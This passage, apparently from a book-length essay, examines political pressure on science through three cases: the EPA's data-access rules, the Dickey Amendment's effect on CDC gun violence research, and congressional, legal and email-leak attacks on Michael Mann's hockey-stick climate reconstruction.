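The argument about data access continued after the industry lost in court. Lamar Smith, the House science committee chairman who wanted NSF grants to serve the national interest, twice proposed bills to stop the EPA from using what he called "secret science", but neither became law. In April 2018 Scott Pruitt, the head of the EPA, proposed a similar rule. Milloy attended the announcement and called the rule "one of my proudest achievements".

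The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF 2018) objected that the proposal would stop the EPA from considering health studies unless the underlying data were publicly available "in a manner sufficient for independent validation". Many of the most important studies would fail this test because they use medical records that researchers have promised to keep private. The environmental law group Earthjustice argued that the text came from Smith's bills rather than from the agency's scientists, and traced the strategy back to the tobacco industry. Milloy's involvement supports that account, although a proposal's history is not evidence of whether it would improve science.

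The case for openness is strong in itself. *Modernizing EPA Science Policies*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warns against assuming that a claim is scientific merely because a peer-reviewed journal has published it. Reviewers rarely see raw data, and psychologists and cancer biologists have learned from failed replications how often published results are wrong. People who have to pay for an expensive regulation can fairly expect an independent check of the numbers.

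Removing names from the data is often not enough to protect the participants. Rice told the House science committee about a 2017 study in which researchers identified some participants in an air pollution study from anonymised records, using other public data and commercial software. Health studies of this kind often record where people live, which makes identification easier.

The Harvard air pollution study shows that outsiders can check a study's data without publishing them. The research team gave its records to the Health Effects Institute, a research body that the EPA and car makers fund jointly, on condition that it keep them confidential. Independent analysts recalculated the results and reported in 2000 that they had largely confirmed them. A rule requiring this kind of audit for major regulations would have met most of the reasonable demands for transparency, though the audits would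 have taken time and money.

The EPA's final rule, published in January 2021, went partway in this direction. It no longer excluded studies with confidential data but told officials to give them less weight. A federal judge in Montana struck the rule down within a month, at the request of the EPA under President Biden, because the agency had issued it under a power meant for internal housekeeping.

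President Trump returned to the idea in May 2025 with an order titled "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It requires all federal agencies to rely on work that is reproducible, transparent and open about uncertainty, and to publish the data and models behind influential findings where the law allows. Few scientists would object to these principles, and the exception for legal limits makes the order milder than Pruitt's first proposal. Critics are more worried about enforcement, because the order puts a senior political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations. An appointee who dislikes an assessment can nearly always find some uncertainty that it could have discussed at greater length, or some data that could not be published. Misinformation studies that use private Facebook records would be as easy to fault on these grounds as studies that use medical records.

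## Restricting a budget line: the Dickey Amendment and gun violence research

The tobacco companies wanted officials to disregard any relative risk below 2. That rule would not have excluded a 1993 study, funded by the CDC, that found a relative risk of 2.7 for homicide in homes with guns. The National Rifle Association (NRA) and its allies in Congress instead targeted the CDC's spending on firearm research, which was about $2.6 million a year. In 1996 Congress redirected that amount to another subject and barred the CDC from promoting gun control. Neither step banned research on guns, but the CDC almost entirely stopped funding it for more than 20 years, mainly because its officials feared losing more money if they continued.

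### Kellermann's study of guns in the home

Arthur Kellermann, an emergency physician, and his colleagues studied whether keeping a gun at home protects the people who live there. *Gun ownership as a risk factor for homicide in the home* (1993) covered every homicide in three metropolitan counties, in Ohio, Tennessee and Washington State. Of the 1,860 killings, 444 took place in the victim's own home. The team interviewed someone who could answer for each victim and compared the answers with those of a neighbour of the same sex, race and age range, which gave them 388 matched pairs.

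They reported an odds ratio, which is the odds that a victim's home contained a gun divided by the odds that a neighbour's did. Because few people are killed at home, the ratio is close to a relative risk. The unadjusted ratio was 1.6. After the team adjusted for differences between the households, such as drug use, arrests and fights in the home, it rose to 2.7, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.4. Nearly all the extra risk was of being killed by a relative or an intimate acquaintance.

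The increase after adjustment is a little surprising, since adjusting for drugs and violence should remove some of the danger wrongly blamed on guns. But the victims also rented or lived alone more often than their neighbours, and if such people own fewer guns, as they may, adjusting for those factors would raise the figure. Whatever the reason, the published figure depended a good deal on which factors the team included. GunCite's *Gun Ownership as a Risk Factor for Homicide in the Home*, a critique on a gun rights website, points out that the team examined 25 possible risk factors and that only six remained significant in the final model.

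Critics also argued that Kellermann had cause and effect backwards, because people in danger buy guns. The economist John Lott made this argument to a House subcommittee. *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms* (Lott 2019) compares the study to one that finds more recent hospital patients among the dead than among their neighbours and concludes that hospitals kill people. The objection is serious, and asking about arrests and fights only partly addresses it. But people who armed themselves against burglars or gangs should have faced extra risk from strangers, and Kellermann found almost none. The objection is stronger for people who bought a gun because they feared a violent partner.

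Lott adds that the household's own gun was the murder weapon in only 8 of the 444 cases. This matters too, because a household gun that was not used did not kill the victim, though the count is only as complete as the records of where each weapon came from. The study also counted only deaths, so it missed cases in which an intruder saw a gun and ran away.

Later studies mostly also found a higher risk. Wiebe (2003), in *Homicide and Suicide Risks Associated with Firearms in the Home*, compared 1,720 homicide victims from a national sample with 8,084 living adults and got an adjusted odds ratio of 1.41. His sample included killings outside the home, so his figure and the earlier three-county figure measure slightly different things, but his is probably a better guide to the country as a whole.

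### The argument that the CDC program was advocacy

The NRA's main complaint was that the CDC was using taxpayers' money to campaign against guns. *Gun Control Advocates Seek Taxpayer Funding, Guise of Legitimacy* (2016), published by the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, sets out the evidence. In 1989 a medical journal quoted Patrick O'Carroll, a CDC official, as planning to "systematically build a case that owning firearms causes death". In 1993 two of his colleagues, including Mark Rosenberg, the director of the CDC's injury centre, took part in a conference whose founder wanted handgun ownership to become socially unacceptable. According to NRA-ILA's *Taxpayer-Funded Advocacy* (2021), Rosenberg told The Washington Post in 1994 that guns should become like cigarettes, "dirty, deadly, and banned". Cigarettes were legal, so he may have meant that people should stop admiring guns, but the remark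 was unlikely to reassure gun owners.

A newsletter that the CDC helped fund in spring 1995 is better evidence than any of these remarks. It advised readers to picket gun manufacturers and told them which gun laws to support. Congress had good reason to stop public funding of such advocacy, but a ban on advocacy could have ended the newsletter without affecting studies like Kellermann's.

The NRA said that it did not oppose research itself, only work that was biased, flimsy or meant as advocacy, according to an Associated Press story carried by Medical Xpress (2016). Its lobbyists also like to cite David Hemenway, who directs an injury research centre at Harvard and said he could find serious problems with almost any American study of gun laws. He was probably right, but the weakness of existing studies is as good a reason to fund better ones as it is to end funding.

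### One sentence and $2.6 million

Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican who came to regret the measure, first persuaded the House Appropriations Committee to cut $2.6 million from the CDC's injury program, the amount the agency had reportedly spent on gun violence research the year before. In July 1996 Nita Lowey, a New York Democrat, and Michael Castle, a Delaware Republican, tried to restore the money on the House floor and failed. The final law that September left the CDC's total funding intact, but the accompanying report from House and Senate negotiators set aside exactly $2.6 million for research on traumatic brain injuries. Schwartz (2019) traces these steps in *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders*, a Congressional Research Service briefing.

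The law also contained Dickey's rider, under which none of the money "made available for injury prevention and control" at the CDC "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". The rider does not mention research. Dickey argued that the agency's earlier recommendations amounted to "federally funded political advocacy".

The instruction to transfer the money may not have been binding either. As Schwartz explains, instructions in a report bind an agency only if the law incorporates them, though an agency that ignores them risks angering the members of Congress who decide its budget. The National Cancer Institute had just taken that risk by continuing to fund Stanton Glantz's research on the tobacco industry, but the CDC complied with its instructions.

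### Why the CDC stopped

"Promote" is a vague word. If a study finds that guns at home endanger families, supporters of gun control will quote it, and a hostile congressman can say the CDC promoted their cause. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues write in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that the clause left CDC officials and researchers uncertain about what they could study.

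In 2017, according to Schwartz, CDC officials gave a different account to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. They said the agency had read the clause as a ban on advocacy, not on research or data collection, but had cut back on firearm research because it had already lost the $2.6 million and had learned that further cuts were possible. Both accounts could be true if officials thought research was legal but could not tell which studies would get them into trouble.

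The main threat to the CDC was a budget cut, rather than the legal penalties. An official who deliberately spends money on a purpose Congress has not funded can face a $5,000 fine, two years in prison or dismissal. An agency unsure about a particular study can remove much of that risk by asking the Government Accountability Office for a decision in advance. But such a decision could not stop the appropriations committee from cutting the agency's budget the following year, and nobody had told the CDC how large the cut might be. Hemenway said the agency expected to be called before the committee and threatened with the loss of "large amounts of its funding" if it did any research on guns, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported.

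Congress also renewed the threat every year. It dropped the Coburn amendment against political science after ten months, but it has included Dickey's clause, or one like it, in every health spending law since 1996. Each renewal reminded officials that the same people would review their budget again. Firearm research was a small program, and continuing it put the money for everything else the agency did at risk. Giving it up was the safe decision, even for an official who thought it legal and useful. By 2012 CDC spending on the subject had fallen by 96 per cent.

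A narrower and harsher law might have done less damage. If Congress had banned specific activities, such as paying for newsletters about legislation, officials would have known what was still allowed.

### The NIH and the 2013 order

In late 2011 Congress extended the restriction to the rest of the Department of Health and Human Services, including the NIH. The NIH told the government auditors that it did not consider the clause very limiting and still had a broad range of work on preventing violence, some of it on firearm safety. Unlike the CDC, the NIH had not lost $2.6 million. The same wording had different effects at the two agencies, which is good evidence that the wording alone did not stop the CDC.

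Officials may still have become more cautious. In his testimony, Lott used a federal grants database to show how much spending rose after 2014. Subtracting his figures for one period from those for another shows an earlier fall, from about $4.4 million a year in 2008–2010 to $1.9 million a year in 2011–2014, when almost all of the money came from the NIH. The extension may have caused this fall by frightening officials, but the database held only 58 projects for those seven years, so the end of a few large grants could also explain it.

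In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The next month President Obama ordered the CDC to sponsor research on the causes and prevention of gun violence. The order was "subject to the availability of appropriations", which only Congress can make. According to Vice, Obama asked Congress for $10 million for the CDC's firearm research in each budget from 2014 to 2017, and Congress refused every time.

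The order achieved more at the NIH and the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department. *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, a history of the field's mentors and students, records that the NIH first used the word "firearm" in a funding announcement in 2013. By 2016 the NIH had funded three studies explicitly about firearm injuries, and the National Institute of Justice had awarded nearly $2 million, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* (2016). Federal spending was $10.8 million a year in 2015–2018, according to Lott, with 89 per cent of it from the NIH.

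### Stark and Shah's estimate of the shortfall

David Stark, a physician, set out to measure the effects of the Dickey Amendment. He and Nigam Shah of Stanford published the results in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in January 2017. For the 30 leading causes of death in the United States, they fitted a model that predicted each cause's federal research funding and number of publications from how many people it killed. They then compared the actual funding and publication numbers with the predictions.

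Guns killed about 350,000 Americans between 2004 and 2014. The Trace (2017) reported that the model predicted nearly $1.4 billion in funding and 38,897 publications for a cause of death with that toll. Gun violence research actually received $22.1 million (1.6 per cent of the prediction) and produced 1,738 publications (4.5 per cent). Motor vehicle accidents killed about 415,000 people over the same period and were the subject of 44,710 publications, slightly more than predicted and about 26 times as many as for guns.

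Stark and Shah also compared guns with sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, and later regretted the comparison. Death certificates attributed 391,000 deaths to sepsis over the whole period, but another CDC study estimated 168,000 to 381,000 in a single year. Stark said that if he could write the paper again, he might emphasise car accidents, whose numbers nobody disputes.

However, the number of deaths is a poor guide to how much research a subject deserves. Lott objects that the model treats a dollar as equally useful against every cause, and that laboratory work on disease costs more than analysing crime records. In *Gun Violence*, the Democratic members of the Joint Economic Committee contrast $63 of federal research money per gun death with nearly $183,000 per HIV death. But research has helped to make HIV deaths rare, which raises spending per death. The comparison with cars is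 less open to such criticism, because studies of road safety also rely heavily on accident records and observing how people behave.

Even if the shortfall is real, the amendment may not have caused it. Falls received less money relative to deaths than guns did, according to ScienceBlog's *Gun violence research underfunded, understudied compared to other leading causes of death*, and no lobby campaigns against research on falls. If the CDC had kept spending $2.6 million a year, it would have added about $29 million over the 11 years. That would have more than doubled federal funding for gun research, but it is only 2 per cent of what the model predicted. If the amendment caused most of the shortfall, it did so by preventing a small program from growing, and nobody can observe how large the program would have become.

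### Lott's objection

Lott is a party to the dispute, since he wrote *More Guns, Less Crime* and runs a centre that often criticises public health research on guns. He told the subcommittee that federal funding had fallen after 1996 but that research "never actually declined". Looking at federal money, medical journals and social science separately helps in judging this claim.

Nobody seriously disputes that federal funding fell. Estimates of what remained vary because many grants were about suicide or alcohol and touched on guns only in passing, but all three estimates here are very small relative to the number of gun deaths. The Trace (2024) puts spending at under $500,000 a year from 2005 to 2015, Stark and Shah's total averages about $2 million a year, and Lott's figures give $3 million for 2008–2014.

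Lott's better point is that most gun research never depended on this money. By his count, only 3.2 per cent of the papers published from 1992 to 2013 acknowledged federal funding. According to HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding*, a later study of papers from 1985 to 2022 found that the NIH funded 16 per cent and the CDC 11 per cent, while 47 per cent had no funding. The federal share is higher in that study partly because it covers several years after the money returned.

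Federally funded papers did not disappear after 1996 either. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 papers that credited a health agency in 1985–1996 and 145 in 1997–2013, a rise from roughly three a year to nine. Some of the later papers must have used grants from before the cut, and authors may have become more careful about naming their funders. The National Institute of Justice also kept funding the subject, but it accounts for only 20 papers in 1997–2013.

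Lott and Ted Alcorn describe nearly the same trend, though their figures look different. Lott found that the number of articles on firearms in medical journals was roughly flat from 1996 to 2012, while the number of pages rose from 459 to 753 in 2002 and then fell back to 456. In *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period* (2016), an interview about his own study, Alcorn gives a fall of 64 per cent, but he measured gun violence's share of all scientific research. Lott says that medical publishing as a whole grew by 133 per cent, so the share of a subject whose output stayed flat would have fallen by 57 per cent.

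Alcorn's employer, the gun control group Everytown for Gun Safety, added to the confusion by wrongly claiming in *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016) that the number of articles had dropped by 64 per cent. Lott is entitled to correct claims like this, but his flat line doesn't suggest a healthy field, because research had been growing quickly until the mid-1990s.

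Lott also complains that counts of medical papers leave out economists and criminologists. Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, included the social sciences. They searched a large database for American studies of gun violence and looked for the years when the trend in those studies' share of all publications changed. The table shows the average yearly change in that share.

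| Discipline | First rise | Middle period | Later rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical sciences | +20.9% (1981–1996) | No significant change (1996–2008) | +17.7% (2008–2018) |
| Life sciences | +14.8% (1981–1998) | −5.0% (1998–2012) | +26.1% (2012–2018) |
| Social and behavioural sciences | +12.4% (1984–2001) | −9.8% (2001–2011) | +17.0% (2011–2018) |

The social sciences, which ought to have made up for any losses in medicine, had the steepest significant fall in the share of papers about guns. That share fell by 9.8 per cent a year for ten years, or about 64 per cent in total. Social science publishing would have had to grow almost threefold in that decade to keep the number of gun papers steady, but in this database it grew by less than that over all 38 years. The number of gun papers must therefore have fallen too, so Lott's claim that research never declined is wrong for social science.

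The amendment is harder to blame for this fall. Chien and colleagues suggest a delayed effect, since papers appear years after the grants that pay for them. But the CDC mainly funded health research, so its withdrawal should have hurt medicine more than sociology. Homicide also fell sharply during the 1990s, which may have led criminologists to study other subjects. In all three disciplines, the share began to rise again by 2012, just after Congress extended the restriction and well before the CDC got any new money. Public alarm about shootings probably affects the number of papers at least as much as federal grants do.

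Grants may matter more for whether people can make a career in the field. Alcorn found only about a dozen researchers actively publishing on gun violence in any given year, and that number had not grown appreciably when the number of papers recovered in 2013 and 2014. Lott's count of papers cannot show whether experts left or students stayed away, because it counts a doctor's only article on gunshot wounds the same as an article by a specialist.

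Lott and the NRA both reply that private donors can pay for the research, and to some extent they did. In Lott's data, the share of papers with funding from outside the federal government rose from about 6 per cent before 2000 to 15 per cent afterwards. But the NRA complains that the Joyce Foundation, one of the best-known donors, supports both Hemenway's centre at Harvard and a group that wants to ban handguns. The amendment left researchers more dependent on donors who also paid for advocacy, although Dickey had wanted to separate gun research from advocacy.

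## Demanding emails and data: Michael Mann and climate science

Climate research was harder to defund than gun research, because about a dozen federal agencies were spending close to $2 billion a year on it by the mid-2000s. Its opponents mostly sought individual scientists' records instead. Between 2005 and 2015, two congressional committees, a state attorney general and a private legal group demanded data, computer code or correspondence, and someone stole a large collection of emails from a British university.

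Even if she has done nothing wrong, a scientist who refuses a demand for records seems to have something to hide, and one who complies lets her opponents search thousands of messages for a few that sound bad. Several such demands grew out of a dispute over one graph.

### The hockey stick graph

Thermometer readings are plentiful only from the middle of the nineteenth century. To estimate earlier temperatures, researchers use "proxies" such as tree rings, corals and ice cores, which vary with the climate. In 1998 Michael Mann and Raymond Bradley, both at the University of Massachusetts, and Malcolm Hughes, of the University of Arizona, combined more than 100 proxies to estimate temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere since 1400. They worked out how the proxies had varied with measured temperatures between 1902 and 1980, checked that relationship against thermometer readings from 1854 to 1901,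 and applied it to earlier centuries.

A year later Mann, Bradley and Hughes (1999), in *Northern Hemisphere Temperatures During the Past Millennium*, extended the estimate back to the year 1000. Their graph sloped gently downward for about 850 years and then rose steeply, like a hockey stick lying on its side. Only 12 proxies went back that far, and without one of them, a summary of North American tree rings, the reconstruction failed its statistical checks. Some of the high-altitude trees behind that summary had grown faster than local temperatures could explain, perhaps because carbon dioxide was fertilising them, and the team corrected for this. They warned that the evidence before 1400 was too uncertain for firm conclusions, but judged that the 1990s were probably the warmest decade in at least a millennium.

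The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, displayed the graph prominently in its 2001 report. A graph of past temperatures can show how unusual recent warming is but can't establish its cause. Many people nevertheless took the graph as proof that humans were warming the planet.

### How centring affects principal components

North America had far more tree-ring records than anywhere else, so Mann's team condensed them with principal component analysis, which finds weighted combinations of many series that capture as much of their variation as possible. The first principal component captures the most. Analysts normally start by subtracting each series' average over the whole period, but Mann's team subtracted its average for 1902–1980.

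Stephen McIntyre, who had worked in the mining business, and the economist Ross McKitrick discovered this step and worked out its effect. Their paper *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance* (2005) explains that the method counts a difference between the twentieth century and earlier centuries as extra variation. If a series has variance *s*² around its average *a*, and the analyst subtracts a different number *m*, the average squared value is *s*² + (*a* − *m*)². If the series' twentieth-century average lies one standard deviation away from its long-run average, its apparent variance doubles. At Sheep Mountain, a site with ancient bristlecone pines, the difference was 1.6 standard deviations, which multiplies the variance by about 3.6. (Mann's team also rescaled each series, which changes the exact amounts.) A series with no such difference gains nothing, so the first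 component, which favours series that vary a lot, will favour those shaped like a hockey stick, whether the blade points up or down.

McIntyre and McKitrick tested this on 10,000 sets of artificial tree-ring data. Each set contained 70 series that drifted as real tree rings do but had no underlying trend. With the 1902–1980 average, the first component had a hockey-stick shape more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 15.3 per cent using the normal method. In the real data, 15 sites with bristlecone and closely related pines accounted for 93 per cent of the variance in the first component. Mann's team had already suspected that high-altitude trees of this kind were responding to carbon dioxide.

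Huybers (2005), an outsider to the dispute, then checked the critics' work in *Comment on "Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance"*. He reproduced the bias but thought they had exaggerated it. They had used the right average but had not put the series on a common scale, and he found that this pushed the result too far the other way. He also found a mistake in the test they had used to declare the fifteenth-century part of the reconstruction statistically insignificant. The table shows his results for the North American trees. The index is the gap between the 1902–1980 average and the 1400–1980 average, in standard deviations.

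| Preparation of the data | Index of the first component | Variance it explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1902–1980 average subtracted (Mann and colleagues) | 1.6 | 38% |
| Full-period average subtracted (McIntyre and McKitrick) | 0.3 | 19% |
| Full-period average subtracted, series put on a common scale (Huybers) | 0.8 | 17% |

By Huybers's method, the bend in the first component was about half as large as in the version by Mann's team. But the first component of one continent's trees is only one input to the estimate of the hemisphere's temperature. With normal centring, the pines' pattern moves from the first component to the fourth, and an analyst who keeps enough components will still include it. In a blog post, *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick* (2005), Mann rejected as false the charge that centring had created the hockey stick. Wahl and Ammann rebuilt the reconstruction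 back to 1400 and agreed that the centring made no significant difference, provided that the components kept all the relevant information. This left a harder disagreement about whether a few stands of mountain pines should have so much influence over an estimate for the whole hemisphere.

### The National Research Council's verdict

Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who chaired the House science committee, asked the National Research Council to settle the dispute. Its statisticians repeated the critics' experiment in a simpler form, described in *Statistical Background* (2006). They generated 50 trendless series of 600 values, centred each on the mean of its last 100, and again got a first principal component with a false bend.

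The National Research Council's full report, *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006), did not recommend Mann's principal components method but concluded that it did not "unduly influence" the hemispheric result, because teams that did not use principal components had drawn similar curves. The committee was more concerned that the reconstruction relied heavily on trees from the Great Basin, in the western United States, for the years before the sixteenth century. It also found that researchers in general had underestimated the uncertainty of their reconstructions.

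The National Research Council committee had high confidence that the last few decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years. It had less confidence in estimates for the years 900 to 1600, but called it "plausible" that the late twentieth century was the warmest period in a thousand years. It had even less confidence in the claims Mann's team had made about the 1990s and 1998. The committee also said that such reconstructions "are not the primary evidence" that human activity is warming the climate. McIntyre and McKitrick had therefore found a real error, but it had not produced the main result. Mann, Zhang and colleagues (2008) later used many more proxies in *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations*, and concluded that recent warmth was unusual for at least the past 1,300 years, even without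 tree-ring data.

### Barton's letters and the Wegman report

Joe Barton, a Texas Republican, chaired a different House committee, Energy and Commerce. On 23 June 2005 he and Ed Whitfield of Kentucky wrote to Mann, Bradley, Hughes, the chairman of the IPCC and the director of the NSF. They asked the three scientists for "all financial support" they had ever received, the funding source of every study and "all data archives" for everything they had published, according to a protest letter by Waxman (2005). Mann's reply to Barton (2005) shows that they also asked him to explain his part in the IPCC report. Barton relied on his committee's general power of oversight. His letters were only requests, but the recipients knew that a subpoena could follow.

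Steven Milloy, who had run the tobacco-backed campaign for "sound science", defended Barton in *Tree Ring Circus*. He argued that the public had paid for the research and that Barton was making scientific debate possible, because Mann had refused to hand over his computer code. Milloy had a point about openness, since Mann's team had not described the centring step in print, and McIntyre and McKitrick complained that the calculations for the fifteenth century were still missing. The National Research Council agreed that better access to data would increase confidence in such work. But McIntyre and McKitrick had found the centring step in a program on Mann's public file server and had published their analysis four months before Barton wrote. Debate was clearly possible without Barton, and a list of every grant a scientist has received does not help anyone check a principal component calculation.

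Boehlert called the investigation "misguided and illegitimate", the Ecological Society of America reported, while Barton's spokesman said such requests were routine for the committee. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education's *Demand for Their Data on Climate Chills Scientists* (2005), the demand covered hundreds of studies. The three scientists answered in July, and Barton issued no subpoena. The direct effect on them was mostly lost time, but other climate scientists now knew that a prominent paper could bring a similar demand.

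Barton also obtained his own review from a small team led by Edward Wegman, a statistician at George Mason University. Wegman reported in July 2006 that McIntyre and McKitrick were right about the centring. He also mapped Mann's connections to 43 co-authors and suggested that the field was too close-knit to review its own work properly. His team did not test whether correct centring would change the temperature curve. Wegman told the committee, "Method Wrong + Answer Correct = Bad Science." That standard is reasonable for a statistics journal, but legislators also need to know whether the answer was correct.

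In 2011 a journal retracted a paper that Wegman and colleagues had developed from the network analysis, because it contained copied passages. His university reprimanded him over the paper but found no misconduct in the report to Congress.

### The stolen emails

In November 2009, three weeks before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published more than 1,000 emails, written over 13 years, from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England. The police concluded that outsiders had broken into the university's server and stolen them, but never identified the intruders.

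Newspapers around the world quoted a 1999 email in which Phil Jones, later the unit's director, said he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in tree-ring density at some northern sites, which had dropped since about 1960 while nearby thermometers showed warming. Many readers assumed instead that temperatures had been falling and that Jones had concealed it. Jones's colleagues had published the discrepancy in 1998, and the National Research Council discussed it at length. For the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report, Jones had cut off the misleading part of the tree-ring record and continued the line with thermometer readings. By "trick" he meant a clever technique, and he took the idea from a graph in which Mann had shown both kinds of data.

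This explanation shows that Jones was not hiding a fall in temperature, but the cover graph was still flawed. Readers could not tell that a single line combined two kinds of evidence. They also could not see that the tree-ring data failed to reflect the warming after 1960, which was a reason to doubt whether the data reflected earlier warm periods.

The other famous phrase came from Kevin Trenberth, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. He wrote in October 2009 that scientists could not account for "the lack of warming at the moment" and that this was "a travesty". He was complaining about satellites and ocean sensors, which he had argued in a paper that year were too imprecise to show where the heat went in a cool year. He did not doubt that the planet was gaining heat.

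Some of the other messages were harder to excuse. In 2008, after someone requested correspondence about an IPCC report, Jones asked Mann to delete his emails on the subject and to ask a colleague to do the same. Britain's information regulator said the university had not dealt with requests as the law required, but the time limit for a prosecution had expired.

### What the inquiries found

A House of Commons committee and two panels appointed by the university investigated in 2010. Pennsylvania State University, Mann's employer by then, held its own inquiry, and the NSF's inspector general reviewed his case in 2011. None found that anyone had fabricated data.

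The most thorough inquiry, led by the retired civil servant Muir Russell, found no reason to doubt the scientists' "rigour and honesty". It called the 1999 cover graph misleading and criticised "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" by both the scientists and the university. Russell's team tested the accusation that the unit had withheld essential temperature data. They downloaded readings from public sources, wrote their own program in about two days and got much the same warming trend.

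Sceptics objected that the university had chosen two of the panels investigating it. This is a fair criticism of the British inquiries, but it does not apply to the NSF's inspector general or to Russell's temperature test, which anyone could repeat.

Jones had stepped aside as director during the inquiries. He received death threats and later said he had considered suicide. The unit's scientists had resisted requests for data partly because they saw the requests as harassment. They had some reason to, since about 60 arrived within a few days in July 2009. But resisting made matters worse, because secrecy was the only accusation that the emails later confirmed.

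### Why private correspondence is useful to an attacker

People emailing colleagues who already know the subject use shorthand, insult their rivals and think aloud about weaknesses in their own work. Anyone with 13 years of such messages can pick out the worst dozen phrases, and a phrase like "hide the decline" takes much longer to explain than to read. The Russell inquiry reported eight months after the leak, when most newspapers had stopped covering the story.

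When data are published, other people can check a critic's claim that a calculation is wrong by repeating it, as Huybers did, and the critic may turn out to be mistaken. An email about a rival's paper contains no calculation to repeat, so a critic can only invite readers to judge the writer's character, usually without the rest of the conversation. In 2012 Mann sued two writers for defamation after they accused him of fraud, even though several inquiries had already cleared him.

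Private papers sometimes prove serious wrongdoing, as the tobacco companies' files did, so scientists cannot claim that correspondence should always stay private. But the tobacco files came out through lawsuits that made specific allegations, and a judge heard both sides explain what the documents meant. Whoever published the East Anglia emails made no allegation that the scientists could answer before the emails came out.

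### Public opinion after the emails

Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities asked a national sample of Americans about climate change in November 2008 and repeated the survey in January 2010, two months after the leak. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 per cent, and trust in scientists as a source of information on the subject fell from 83 to 74 per cent. The researchers concluded that the emails had contributed to both changes, but that the loss of trust was concentrated among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values.

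Other polling suggests that the emails caused little of the fall in belief. The Pew Research Center asked a similar question and found a drop from 71 per cent in April 2008 to 57 per cent in October 2009, a month before the leak. The recession and a partisan fight over a bill to limit carbon emissions are more likely causes. In the 2010 survey, only about three in ten people had heard of the emails. Around half of those, or about one American in seven, said the story had made them more certain that warming was not happening, and many of them probably had doubts already.

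By September 2012, belief in global warming was back to 70 per cent in the Yale and George Mason surveys. The leak seems to have hurt the scientists much more than it changed public opinion. It also gave politicians who already opposed them a reason to ask for more emails.

### Two rulings in Virginia

In April 2010 Ken Cuccinelli, Virginia's Republican attorney general, served civil investigative demands on the University of Virginia, where Mann had worked from 1999 to 2005. He wanted documents on five grants worth nearly $500,000 in total, along with Mann's correspondence with about 40 other people. He relied on the Virginia Fraud Against Taxpayers Act, which lets the state recover money obtained by deception. Stephen McIntyre, who had spent years criticising Mann's work, publicly called the demand "repugnant".

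The university challenged the demand in court and won. The trial judge ruled that Cuccinelli had not explained what Mann was supposed to have done wrong, and noted that four of the five grants were federal. Cuccinelli appealed and issued a narrower demand. In March 2012 the Virginia Supreme Court ended the case on a different ground. The act allowed the attorney general to send such demands to a "person", and the court held that a state university was not one.

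Mann and his co-authors wrote in the Association for Psychological Science's magazine that the court had rejected the demands "with prejudice", so Cuccinelli could not bring them again. This is correct, but the court said nothing about academic freedom or whether the suspicion was reasonable. The act's definition of a person includes corporations, so a private university could not have used the same defence. The University of Virginia spent well over half a million dollars of private funds on legal fees.

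Meanwhile, in January 2011, a private group called the American Tradition Institute and a Republican state legislator requested many of the same emails under Virginia's Freedom of Information Act, which did not require them to allege any wrongdoing. The university released about 1,800 emails and withheld about 12,000 under an exemption for unpublished research records "of a proprietary nature". The institute argued that "proprietary" covered only information with commercial value, and that Mann's old emails had none.

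The Virginia Supreme Court sided with the university in April 2014. It reasoned that the legislature had wanted public universities to keep up with private ones, and that public universities would struggle to recruit professors if their correspondence might not stay confidential. This ruling protects researchers far better than the one from 2012, but only in Virginia. The same group, under a new name, requested emails from the University of Arizona, including those of Mann's co-author Hughes, and the Arizona courts ordered their release after years of litigation. The Virginia case also prompted supporters to start a legal defense fund for climate scientists.

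### The subpoena to NOAA

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) keeps one of the main records of global temperature. In June 2015 its scientists published a revised version in *Science*. Ships tend to record warmer water than buoys, and buoys had been replacing ships, so the old record had understated recent warming. The corrected record showed little sign of the "pause" in warming since about 2000 that sceptics often cited.

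Lamar Smith, the chairman of the House science committee, suspected that NOAA had altered the data to help President Obama's climate policy. That October he subpoenaed the agency's data and internal communications, which new House rules let him do without a committee vote. NOAA pointed out that the data and methods were already public and sent staff to brief the committee, but refused to hand over its scientists' emails. In December Smith postponed his demand for those emails and asked first for other officials' messages, which NOAA began to supply.

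Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, working independently of NOAA, settled the scientific question without any emails. They built separate ocean records from buoys, satellites and floating sensors, and reported in January 2017 that all of them agreed with NOAA's new version. A month later John Bates, a retired NOAA scientist, complained that the agency's researchers had rushed their paper and had not archived their data properly. Smith treated this as vindication, but Bates told reporters he was not accusing anyone of tampering with data. As in Mann's case, the critics were partly right about procedure, but the result held up.

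### The position in 2025–26

Since Trump returned to office, the government has put pressure on climate research more directly. In April 2025 it dismissed the nearly 400 volunteer experts who were writing the next National Climate Assessment, which federal law requires. In December the White House budget director announced a plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, where Trenberth had worked.

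The Energy Department had also commissioned a report from five researchers who doubt parts of the mainstream account of climate change, including Ross McKitrick and John Christy. Christy had sat on the National Research Council committee that judged the hockey stick's main conclusion plausible. The EPA cited the report in July 2025 when it proposed to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and it completed the withdrawal in February 2026.

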